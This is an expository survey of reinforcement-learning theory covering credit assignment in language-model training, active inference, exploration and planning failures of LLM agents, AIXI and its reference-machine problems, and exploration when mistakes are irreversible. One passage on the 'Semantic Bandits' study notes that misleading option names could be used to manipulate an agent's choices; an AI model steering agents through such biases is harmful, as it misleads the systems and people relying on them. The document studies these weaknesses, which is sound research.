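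Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, explain that model-free learning achieves strong final performance in continuous control but needs many interactions, because it uses each sample only to update the policy or the value estimates. A model-based agent can use the same sample to improve a model and then plan with that model many times.

### Credit assignment in language models

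A reward often arrives long after the actions that produced it, so the learner has to work out which actions mattered. This credit assignment problem has become important for language models because companies train them on the outcomes of tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the subject from January 2024 to July 2026.

When a model learns to solve mathematics problems, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The only reward comes at the end and depends on whether the answer is correct. When a model learns to work as an agent, it makes more sense to treat a whole turn as one action, which may include a call to a tool. The environment responds between turns, and the model observes only part of the environment's state.

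A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO gives every token in an answer that answer's advantage, including the false starts in a correct solution. This can still work because the updates to tokens that appear equally in good and bad answers tend to cancel out over many samples.

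The cancellation becomes less reliable as the sequence gets longer. Zhang gives lengths of about 500 tokens for easy mathematics problems and more than 30,000 for hard ones. Agents commonly take 10 to over 100 turns, and in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of one wrong tool call on the third turn, dozens of sound later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find that a single pass or fail also becomes less informative in evaluation as tasks get longer.

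Researchers have responded by creating feedback for intermediate steps. Some train a separate model to score each step. Others run the model to completion many times from an intermediate point and use the average result as that point's value. Chen and colleagues warn that if the step-by-step scores used to train agents and those used to evaluate them rest on the same assumptions about progress, the two sets of scores may have the same errors.

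Records of past runs may not contain enough information to assign credit. Zhang proves that text histories, actions and rewards may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent handles server faults by either restarting the server or waiting. Half the faults need a restart and half need time. The agent always chooses correctly using a clue missing from the log, so every run succeeds. The log is then equally consistent with a world in which restarting always works and waiting works half the time, and with the reverse. Restoring the same situation and trying the other action would settle the question, but feeding the same text to the model again does not return the server to its earlier state.

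### Learning in the weights and in the context

Training changes a model's weights, and the changes carry over into every later conversation. During a conversation the weights normally stay fixed, but the model can still adapt to results that appear in its context. If those results include rewards, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

Formally, training changes the policy, while in-context learning occurs when a fixed policy responds to a growing history. The best plan for three corridor trips, which is to use the short corridor until it fails and then switch to the long one, is also a fixed policy. The robot learns about the floor as it follows this policy. Policy-gradient training can produce such a policy if it rewards the model for results over many trips on floors whose condition varies, because a policy that uses early evidence then gets more reward.

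A model loses what it has learned in context when the context is cleared, unless the surrounding software stores it. Chen and colleagues call this software the harness. It runs the tools, manages memory and retries failed steps. They distinguish it from the agent, which is the model and the way its outputs become actions. They find that the harness often limits how long a task the system can finish, so a test of the complete system doesn't measure the model alone.

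### Active inference

Active inference is a rival account of how agents choose actions. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it from the free energy principle, which describes cognition as minimising free energy, a measure of how badly an internal model fits the world. Perception then amounts to approximate Bayesian updating, and the agent acts by choosing the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

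An active-inference agent has no separate reward. Its goals take the form of a probability distribution $\tilde P(o)$ that gives high probability to the observations it prefers. In the most common version, which Wei sets out, the expected free energy of an action is

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\big[\log \tilde P(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(s \mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid a)\big)\big]$$

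where $Q$ stands for the agent's predictions. The first expectation is high if the agent expects observations it prefers. The second is the expected information gain, the average distance between the agent's beliefs before and after the observation. Both carry minus signs, so minimising $G$ favours actions that are rewarding, informative or both.

The framework has much in common with expected-reward planning. If the logarithm of the preference equals the reward, up to a constant, the goal-related term is expected reward, and *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) notes that removing the information terms leaves expected utility. The framework differs in giving information value even if the agent can never use it. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, presents this as an advantage, because an agent with no rewarding outcomes to pursue would still build a better model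 of its world. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes the framework as a combination of Bayesian decision theory and optimal experimental design.

A trip through the short corridor reduces the robot's uncertainty by an average of 0.205 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the log-preference equals the reward, that trip scores 0.60 + 0.205 = 0.805, against 0.65 for the long corridor. The robot would take the short corridor even on its last trip, when it can no longer use what it learns. To a reward planner, the same information is worth nothing on the last trip, 0.06 with one trip to follow, and about 0.14 with two. If a designer multiplies the preferences by five, the scores become 3.205 for the short corridor and 3.25 for the long one, so the robot takes the long corridor.

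This dependence on scale matters for a central claim about active inference, that it balances exploration against reward without a hand-tuned setting. Cooper and Velasquez prove that, when gathering information leaves the hidden state unchanged, minimising a recursive form of expected free energy is the same as maximising reward plus information gain, with the information gain given a weight of exactly 1. They conclude that nothing is left to tune. But rewards are not naturally measured in nats, so someone still has to decide how many nats a parcel is worth. Nuijten and de Vries state that the scale of the preferences takes the place of an exploration weight.

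A weight of 1 did well in Cooper and Velasquez's experiments, though it was not always best. In a navigation problem on an 8 × 8 grid, their agent succeeded 66.5% of the time, while a reward-only planner that looked equally far ahead succeeded 2.5% of the time. They report which weight earned the most reward in five environments, and it was 1 in two of them and 0.5 in the other three. In one environment where a wrong answer lost only as much reward as a right one earned, their agent gathered too much information. The bonus seems most useful as a substitute for planning further ahead when the agent can't do so.

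Wei reaches a similar view from theory. Standard active inference compares fixed sequences of actions and does not plan to change course after an observation. The information term partly makes up for this and brings the agent closer to the Bayes-optimal policy, but it can also distract the agent from its task. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, show that the standard scheme can choose optimally in a POMDP when it plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further. A recursive version that anticipates later beliefs can choose optimally over any finite number of steps.

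Critics also dispute where expected free energy comes from. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) show that it does not follow from minimising free energy into the future, as its supporters have often claimed. Ordinary free energy penalises beliefs for moving away from the prior, and the extension to the future that they consider most natural discourages exploration. The information-seeking term therefore needs a separate justification. They propose a different quantity, based on the divergence between predicted and desired futures, that keeps the term. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) shows that a common form of active inference matches the standard Bayesian search for information only if the agent's posterior is exact and outcomes are deterministic. With random outcomes, the agent also favours predictable observations.

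These differences affect working systems. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) found that the information term can discourage exploration, depending on how programmers define the distributions, and one agent chose the action "down" almost exclusively. More recently, Nuijten and de Vries got better results with an agent that learns its world model from scratch, which they tested on four control problems in which reward is rare. In its tenth episode, it kept a pendulum upright for 75% of the steps and a pole on a moving cart upright for 89%, more than any of the reinforcement-learning methods they compared it with, including one with an exploration bonus tuned for each problem. Without the information terms, the same agent failed to reach the goal in its tenth episode on three of the four problems, although a random policy reached it. This is strong evidence for rewarding information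 when rewards are rare, but it doesn't settle whether the free energy principle is the right reason for doing it.

### How language-model agents explore

The simplest test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. UCB1, a standard algorithm for this problem, scores each option by adding a bonus to its average reward so far, then picks the option with the highest score. The bonus is larger for options the agent has tried less often.

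Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested whether the names of the options affect how language models explore. In the main experiment, three options gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and a model had ten turns. Some names were random strings. Others suggested a ranking, such as "Highest" and "Lowest", and the researchers assigned these either correctly or with the best and worst swapped. They ran three models ten times in each condition and measured regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, scaled so that always choosing the worst gives 1. UCB1's regret was 0.15, exactly the regret that comes from trying each option once.

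With random names, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.16 when told it faced a bandit problem. Correct rankings reduced this to 0.00 and swapped rankings raised it to 0.79. In the clothing recommendation task with swapped rankings, OLMo-3.1 32B had a regret of 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option on every turn in all ten runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly matched UCB1, but its regret rose to 0.56 in the clothing task when the clothes with the highest reward were wrong for the weather. The comparison between models is not entirely fair because Qwen and OLMo had only 150 tokens for thinking and Gemini had no limit.

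Trusting a label can be reasonable. A Bayesian agent that was certain of the names would also stay with "Highest", since a payment of 25 doesn't show that another option pays more. But with nine turns left, even modest doubt about the names would justify trying another option once, and the models acted as if they had almost none. When the researchers warned Qwen that names might mislead and told it to explore, its regret fell from 0.79 to about 0.25 with swapped rankings but rose from zero to about 0.17 with correct ones. The models also explored much more when all payments were negative, although the differences between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues point out that someone could exploit such biases to manipulate an agent, for instance by choosing what to call the options.

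Early commitment also appears in tasks without misleading names. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two peers to give work to in each of 50 rounds. A UCB algorithm came to favour the better peer while still trying the other. The language models, run 30 times each, usually chose the same peer in almost every round, and it was often the worse one.

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave language models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution in three kinds of search problem. The problems contained traps, such as branches of a tree where rewards start high but hardly improve. With 36 queries in the tree problem, GPT-5 found solutions worth 0.58 of the maximum, while a simple program that chose branches at random, with a preference for promising ones, reached 0.94. GPT-5 came closer to the simple program on the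 other two problems, scoring 0.85 against 0.94 and 0.68 against 0.77. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent attempts improved the models' results. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting cannot help an optimal searcher on these problems, so the improvement is further evidence that the models commit too early.

In Guiomar and colleagues' button game, extended reasoning did little to improve the models' choice of buttons, and every model lost more than people did by pressing uninformative ones. One model, gpt-oss-20b, used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens to choose buttons and only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer, so too little reasoning about the buttons does not seem to be the cause.

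The problem also occurs in longer tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026) reviewed 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found limited exploration in 38 and memory problems in 27. Adding a period of exploration does not reliably solve the problem. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore an environment before receiving a task, and found that poor exploration could make them less successful than if they had started the task directly.

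### How language-model agents plan

An agent can also fail when it has nothing left to discover, because it does not look far enough ahead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, isolated this problem by having models answer questions by moving through a graph of linked facts. Every graph contained a path to the answer, and the result of each move was certain. The researchers compared four ways of choosing moves:

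- taking the move that looks best at each step;
- beam search, which keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by how good each step looks;
- a short lookahead that simulates what follows each move;
- FLARE, their own method, which simulates several moves ahead, has a language model score the resulting paths, uses those scores to revise the values of earlier moves, and replans after every move.

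The researchers also built traps, moves that look good at first but lead to poor results. Step-by-step choice fell into a trap on the first move 55.6% of the time, beam search 71.9%, short lookahead 23.6%, and FLARE 17.8%. After a first mistake, step-by-step choice recovered in 5.4% of cases and FLARE in 29.7%. When the researchers forced every method to start with the correct move, the differences disappeared, which suggests that early choices caused most of the failures. On the hardest set of questions, average accuracy was 59.8% with step-by-step choice and 71.8% with FLARE.

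Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing the highest-scoring action at each step can be arbitrarily bad, and that beam search of any fixed width doesn't fix this. Their proof allows scores that are unrelated to later rewards. If the scores were correct action-values, choosing the highest-scoring action would be optimal, by the Bellman equation. The theorem therefore shows that short-sighted scores are dangerous, but not whether a particular model's scores are short-sighted.

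Training on outcomes is one way to make those judgements more far-sighted. In ALFWorld, a simulated household with multi-step tasks, a standard prompted agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. The similar results suggest that an agent can get much of the benefit of looking ahead either by computing more when it chooses or from earlier training. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 and versions of GPT-4o, which date from 2024, so the failure rates are weak evidence about newer models trained heavily on long tasks.

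## AIXI, an agent that considers every computable environment

The warehouse robot had only two hypotheses, a dry floor and a slick one, so it could not learn that the floor was damp. An agent meant for any task would need far more hypotheses and a rule for dividing its initial belief among them. Hutter's AIXI has a hypothesis for every environment that a computer program can simulate, and its initial belief favours environments with short programs. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, however fast it ran. Theorists use AIXI as an upper bound on what an agent could achieve, and to find out which problems more computing power would not solve.

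### Environments as programs

A universal Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. AIXI's hypotheses are programs for one such machine, $U$, called the reference machine. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the percepts that follow. A program for the warehouse might take the action "short corridor" and output a reward of 1.

Because actions are inputs that the programs don't have to predict, AIXI treats its own choices as interventions. This avoids the self-delusion of the imitator that took its own choice of box as evidence about the prize. Hutter left open the question of whether the mixture could also cover the agent's actions.

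A program of $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is also the probability of producing the program by flipping a fair coin for every bit. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964 for predicting sequences, without any actions. The Solomonoff prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with $x$ when its program consists of random bits:

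$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

AIXI uses the same sum with actions added. The result is the mixture environment $\xi$, which gives a sequence of percepts the total weight of all programs that would print it in response to the agent's actions:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})\text{ begins with }e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

These programs are deterministic, but the mixture also covers environments that involve chance, such as a corridor where six trips in ten succeed. An equivalent definition mixes probabilistic environments directly and gives each environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

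### The equation

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give AIXI's choice of action at step $t$, when it looks $m$ steps further ahead, as

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{e_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\dots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t+m})=e_{1:t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For each possible future, meaning a sequence of actions and percepts up to step $t+m$, AIXI adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce everything that has happened so far and would also produce that future. It multiplies the result by the total reward in that future. Then it works backwards from the last step, summing over the possible percepts, which the environment determines, and taking the maximum over actions, which the agent chooses. AIXI takes the action with the highest total at step $t$ and repeats the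 whole calculation after the next percept.

The equation needs no separate term for learning, because programs that fail to reproduce the history drop out of the inner sum. AIXI also needs no exploration bonus, because it plans over its beliefs, as did the robot that tried the short corridor with three trips left.

### An example with three programs

Suppose only three programs were possible. In all of them, the long corridor gives a reward of 0.65, and the short corridor gives 1 if it is open and 0 if it is blocked. Real programs would be far longer, but only the differences in length affect each program's share of the total weight.

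| Short corridor | Length | Weight | Share before the first trip | Share after a success | Share after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Always blocked | 11 bits | 1/2048 | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |
| Open on odd-numbered trips | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0 |

A successful first trip through the short corridor rules out "always blocked". The other two programs both predicted the success, so only another trip can distinguish them. Until then, the odds between them stay at 4 to 1, entirely because their lengths differ by two bits.

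With two trips to make, the agent compares its plans by working backwards. If it starts with the short corridor, it succeeds with probability 5/7. After a success, the short corridor is worth 0.80 on the second trip, so the agent uses it again. After a failure, it switches to the long corridor. This plan is worth 5/7 × 1.80 + 2/7 × 0.65 ≈ 1.47. If the agent starts with the long corridor, it learns nothing and the plan is worth 1.30, so AIXI would take the short corridor first.

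The real mixture always contains infinitely many programs that fit the history, including one in which the corridor is open until trip 1,000 and blocked after that. Such a program needs extra bits to specify the exception, so its weight is lower.

### What AIXI's optimality amounts to

The firmest results concern prediction. If the true environment $\mu$ is computable, then for any sequence of actions, the expected squared errors in AIXI's probabilities sum over all time to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long therefore allows a total error of at most about 693, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The proof by Veness and colleagues relies on a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture gives the true environment positive weight, in this case $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

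AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy also converges to the true value while it follows that policy. This on-policy convergence doesn't extend to actions AIXI never takes.

AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value in the mixture environment, which makes it Bayes-optimal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other agent has a higher average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this weighted average as a measure of intelligence in 2007, and by that measure AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent.

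In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter hoped that the optimality theorems for prediction would carry over to AIXI. If they did, he wrote, the field would have a universal model of an optimal agent with no parameters to set. AIXI has almost none. The designer chooses only the reference machine and how to weigh or cut off future rewards, but the choice of machine turned out to matter a great deal.

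### How far AIXI is from being computable

To compute the weight of a history, AIXI would have to determine which programs print it. Some programs run forever without printing the next percept, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can keep improving its estimate of the weight by running every program for longer, but it can never determine how close the estimate is. Functions that a computer can approximate this way are called limit computable.

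In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. They show that AIXI, as usually defined with discounted rewards, is not limit computable, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and no amount of computing may be enough to establish that they are tied. Second, the usual definition of value counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing percepts, and confirming that it never stops would take forever.

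If the agent accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can ignore ties, and a step-by-step definition of value avoids the condition about surviving forever. With both changes, AIXI becomes limit computable, but it still isn't computable in the ordinary sense. An ordinary program can find a nearly optimal policy for any single computable environment that it knows, so the extra difficulty comes from not knowing which environment is the real one.

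### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. This matters little for prediction, because any universal machine can run another machine's programs through a fixed-length translator, so changing machines adds only a constant to the bound on errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that no such guarantee exists for AIXI. The difference arises because the data an agent receives depends on its choices, while a predictor receives the same data whatever it predicts.

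Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as always taking the long corridor. Then imagine an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. They construct a reference machine whose mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

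While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts make the same predictions, so no percept changes the odds between them. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent stays 99% sure that a deviation leads to hell, so it values deviating at no more than about 0.0099. It will therefore follow $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. A robot that earns 0.65 on every trip through the long corridor would never try the short one, even with a grain of truth, unlimited computing power and perfectly accurate predictions of its own rewards.

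The same construction works for other tasks. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, a dogmatic AIXI is right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. But if the agent cares only about its immediate reward, the threat has no effect and AIXI predicts well. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a fixed lifetime, under which every action looks equally good throughout that lifetime.

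These results undermine the claim that AIXI is objectively optimal. An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure when the measure's weights come from another machine. With a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any two policies that differ, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts like the first policy where the two differ, and a reward of 0 forever to an agent that acts like the second. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

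### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the machines in these proofs are contrived and a natural machine would not cause the problem, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines simulate one another, and showed that the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another option is to require short translators to and from some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter object that someone then has to choose the standard machine. This requirement also may not exclude dogmatic machines, because with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a program for the ordinary machine needs at most seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

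A defender of AIXI could also argue that its behaviour is reasonable. Someone who is 99% sure that a door leads to permanent disaster should leave it shut, and every agent has to start with some assumptions. This is a good defence of AIXI as a standard of rational choice given a prior, but a defender who relies on it can no longer claim that AIXI would do well in whatever environment it meets.

A commenter in the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* proposes a more practical solution, a phase of pure learning in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try many different actions. Each deviation that didn't lead to hell would count against the dogmatic hypothesis, and after enough of them, agents with different universal priors should agree. This seems right for short-term forecasts if the forced actions include every option often enough. But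 the operator cannot know how long the phase must last, because a prior can also give high weight to threats that begin only after it ends. For practical systems, Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

### Asymptotic optimality

The agent can also do the extra exploring itself. This approach leads to a standard of success that depends on the environment and not on the agent's prior. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment $\nu$ in the class,

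$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

with probability 1. Here $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value attainable from the agent's current history, so the definition doesn't penalise the agent for opportunities it has already lost. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero, which allows ever rarer lapses.

Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not meet even the weak standard in all computable environments. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp meets it by combining AIXI's pursuit of reward with periods of deliberate exploration, and Leike constructed a limit-computable version. As Kim and Lee note, Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can guarantee that the gap eventually stays below any fixed margin smaller than 1/4. An agent that meets the strong standard must therefore sometimes act at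 random, which can be ruinous where some mistakes are permanent.

### A version that runs on a computer

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation, usually called MC-AIXI. It replaces the two parts of AIXI that no computer could carry out.

For learning, MC-AIXI replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees, which forecast each bit of the next percept from the most recent bits of the history. One tree might use only the last bit, and another the last twenty. Context tree weighting combines all trees up to a set depth, giving simpler trees more weight, without examining them one by one. For planning, MC-AIXI uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

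The program learned several small games from experience. It played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. It also played Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards in which bluffing matters, and learned to reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid. Kim and Lee note that the program can play all three optimally, given enough computation.

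Veness and colleagues prove that its predictions converge if the next percept depends in a fixed way on a limited number of recent steps and the trees are deep enough. These environments are far simpler than the ones AIXI covers. A suffix tree cannot represent most short programs, such as one that counts trips and blocks the corridor on trip 1,000.

### Replacing planning with self-prediction

AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future choices. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced, predicts its future choices instead. It keeps the mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it updates by observing its own actions. At each step it chooses

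$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t}, a)$$

The agent chooses the action with the highest expected return if it behaves afterwards as it predicts it will. This action is at least as good as the predicted behaviour. It also becomes evidence about how the agent behaves, so the next prediction includes any improvement. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people arguably plan like this too, because they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

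Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, but their proof assumes that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that the agent's shortfall from the best possible value would not be much greater after actions it doesn't take than after those it does. They conjectured that this assumption holds except in exotic cases. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

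Kim and Lee consider the assumption unjustified and show how to avoid it. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small probability. Every short sequence of actions then has some chance of occurring, so an agent that learns to predict its actual experience accurately must also learn to predict what would follow from other choices. If this version has a grain of truth for both the environment and its own policy, it eventually stays within a chosen margin of the best attainable value.

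### A universal agent without a model of the environment

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), also drops the mixture over environments. Its hypotheses are rules that predict the agent's return directly from the history and the next action. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally acts at random. It resembles the Q-learner that rated each corridor without representing the floor, but it considers a far larger class of predictors and uses the whole history.

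A return over $H$ steps is known only $H$ steps later, so the agent can't record it immediately. AIQI therefore rotates among several predictors, each using completed returns from widely spaced steps.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, meaning that its gap from the best attainable value eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, predicting returns over 66 steps and acting at random once in 1,000 steps is enough. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes.

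It also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the true distribution of AIQI's returns must be among AIQI's hypotheses. This condition is awkward because the returns depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle. AIXI faces a related difficulty because it is not computable and so does not appear in the environments it considers.

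AIQI can fail when it learns from another agent's records. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 if the agent makes the right move at every step, 0 if it starts correctly but later makes a mistake, and 0.2 if it starts with any other move. If an earlier agent finished the task in only 10% of the attempts it started correctly, the average reward after a correct start in its records is 0.1. AIQI learns from these records to avoid the correct start, although it could have received 1 by making every move correctly. Unlike AIQI, AIXI with a mixture over a class of environments is guaranteed to be able to learn to act optimally from such records throughout that class if any policy can.

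Kim and Lee compared computable versions of the two agents on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI earned more reward for the same running time in all three because it doesn't search through possible futures. The comparison shows how well the agents use computing time more than how well they learn from limited experience, since AIQI's runs lasted 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI's only 10,000.

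### Does AIXI describe trained neural networks?

Some researchers see AIXI as an idealisation of today's AI systems, arguing that both favour simple explanations of their data. Training a language model to predict text penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each next word or part of a word. In base 2, this penalty equals the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. Solomonoff's prior is the ideal limit of such compression.

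Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, develop this argument in two steps. First, training a large enough model on broad enough data could in principle approach universal prediction. Second, Self-AIXI and AIQI show that prediction can replace most of AIXI's planning. A developer could then add explicit planning to a trained predictor and get a general agent. The researchers say this gives some support to the view that current training methods can make substantial progress toward general agents, but they describe their arguments as incomplete and inconclusive.

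There is good reason to doubt that the resemblance is close, because Solomonoff's prior ignores how long a program runs. A short program can print the digits of π starting from the billionth, and AIXI would soon learn to predict them. A neural network does a limited amount of computation for each prediction, so it probably couldn't predict the same digits better than chance. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior", which also penalises long running times, may be a better comparison, though Genewein and colleagues note that agents based on it remain impractical.

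The dependence on the reference machine is a deeper problem for the argument. A network's architecture, training method and data determine which patterns are simple for it, much as a reference machine determines which programs are short. Leike and Hutter's results show that two agents that both favour simplicity can act in opposite ways if they measure it with different reference machines. A network's preference for simple explanations is therefore little help in predicting what it will do unless one also knows what counts as simple for it.

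The evidence on belief updating is also mixed. The language models that Samanta and colleagues tested made errors in forecasting a biased coin, one of the easiest problems for a universal predictor. Genewein and colleagues themselves list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as weaknesses of current models, and they leave open how far trained agents have learned to decide as the theory recommends.

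AIXI may be more useful for understanding failures than for predicting what trained systems will do. A dogmatic AIXI stays in the long corridor because of its prior and its own choices, even though it has unlimited computing power. If a trained agent stopped exploring for the same reason, a larger model or more time to think would not by itself correct the mistake.

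## Exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that keeps trying other actions can correct a mistake like the dogmatic AIXI's, but only if it survives the attempts. Suppose the robot's warehouse also has a stairwell. A robot that falls into it will never deliver anything again, so it can't use what it learned from the fall.

### Two doors

An agent stands in front of two doors that lock behind it. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door to a reward of 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Leike takes this example from Hutter. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

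Until the agent opens a door, both environments give it the same percepts, so it can't work out which one it is in, however much it computes. If it opens the left door with probability $p$, its value is $p$ in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second. The smaller of these is at most 1/2, so no policy can guarantee more than half of the attainable value. Tossing a fair coin guarantees exactly half, while always choosing the same door gives a value of 0 in one of the environments. Opening a door reveals which environment the agent is in, but by then it can't go back.

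The agent's regret is the sum of these losses over $T$ steps, measured against the best policy for the real environment. If regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step shrinks to zero, but an agent that goes through the wrong door has regret $T$.

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that mistakes can be undone. Some assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and others that it is returned to a starting state at regular intervals. SOOPER, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), satisfies a safety constraint throughout learning and has sublinear regret, but it learns over a series of separate episodes. Leike uses a condition called recoverability, which requires that if an agent behaves as badly as possible and then switches to the optimal policy, it can regain nearly all the value it would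 have had, with the shortfall shrinking to zero over time. The two doors violate this condition.

Asymptotic optimality ignores lost opportunities, so an agent behind the wrong door, where every action earns 0, already counts as optimal.

### The cost of trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this lenient standard is dangerous to meet. Their main theorem covers agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. For any such agent and any event, with probability 1, either the event happens to the agent or the event eventually becomes inaccessible, meaning roughly that no actions could bring it about any more. Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), is one such agent. It explores more often the more it expects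 to learn.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it lost the ability to destroy itself. They note that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital this ability.

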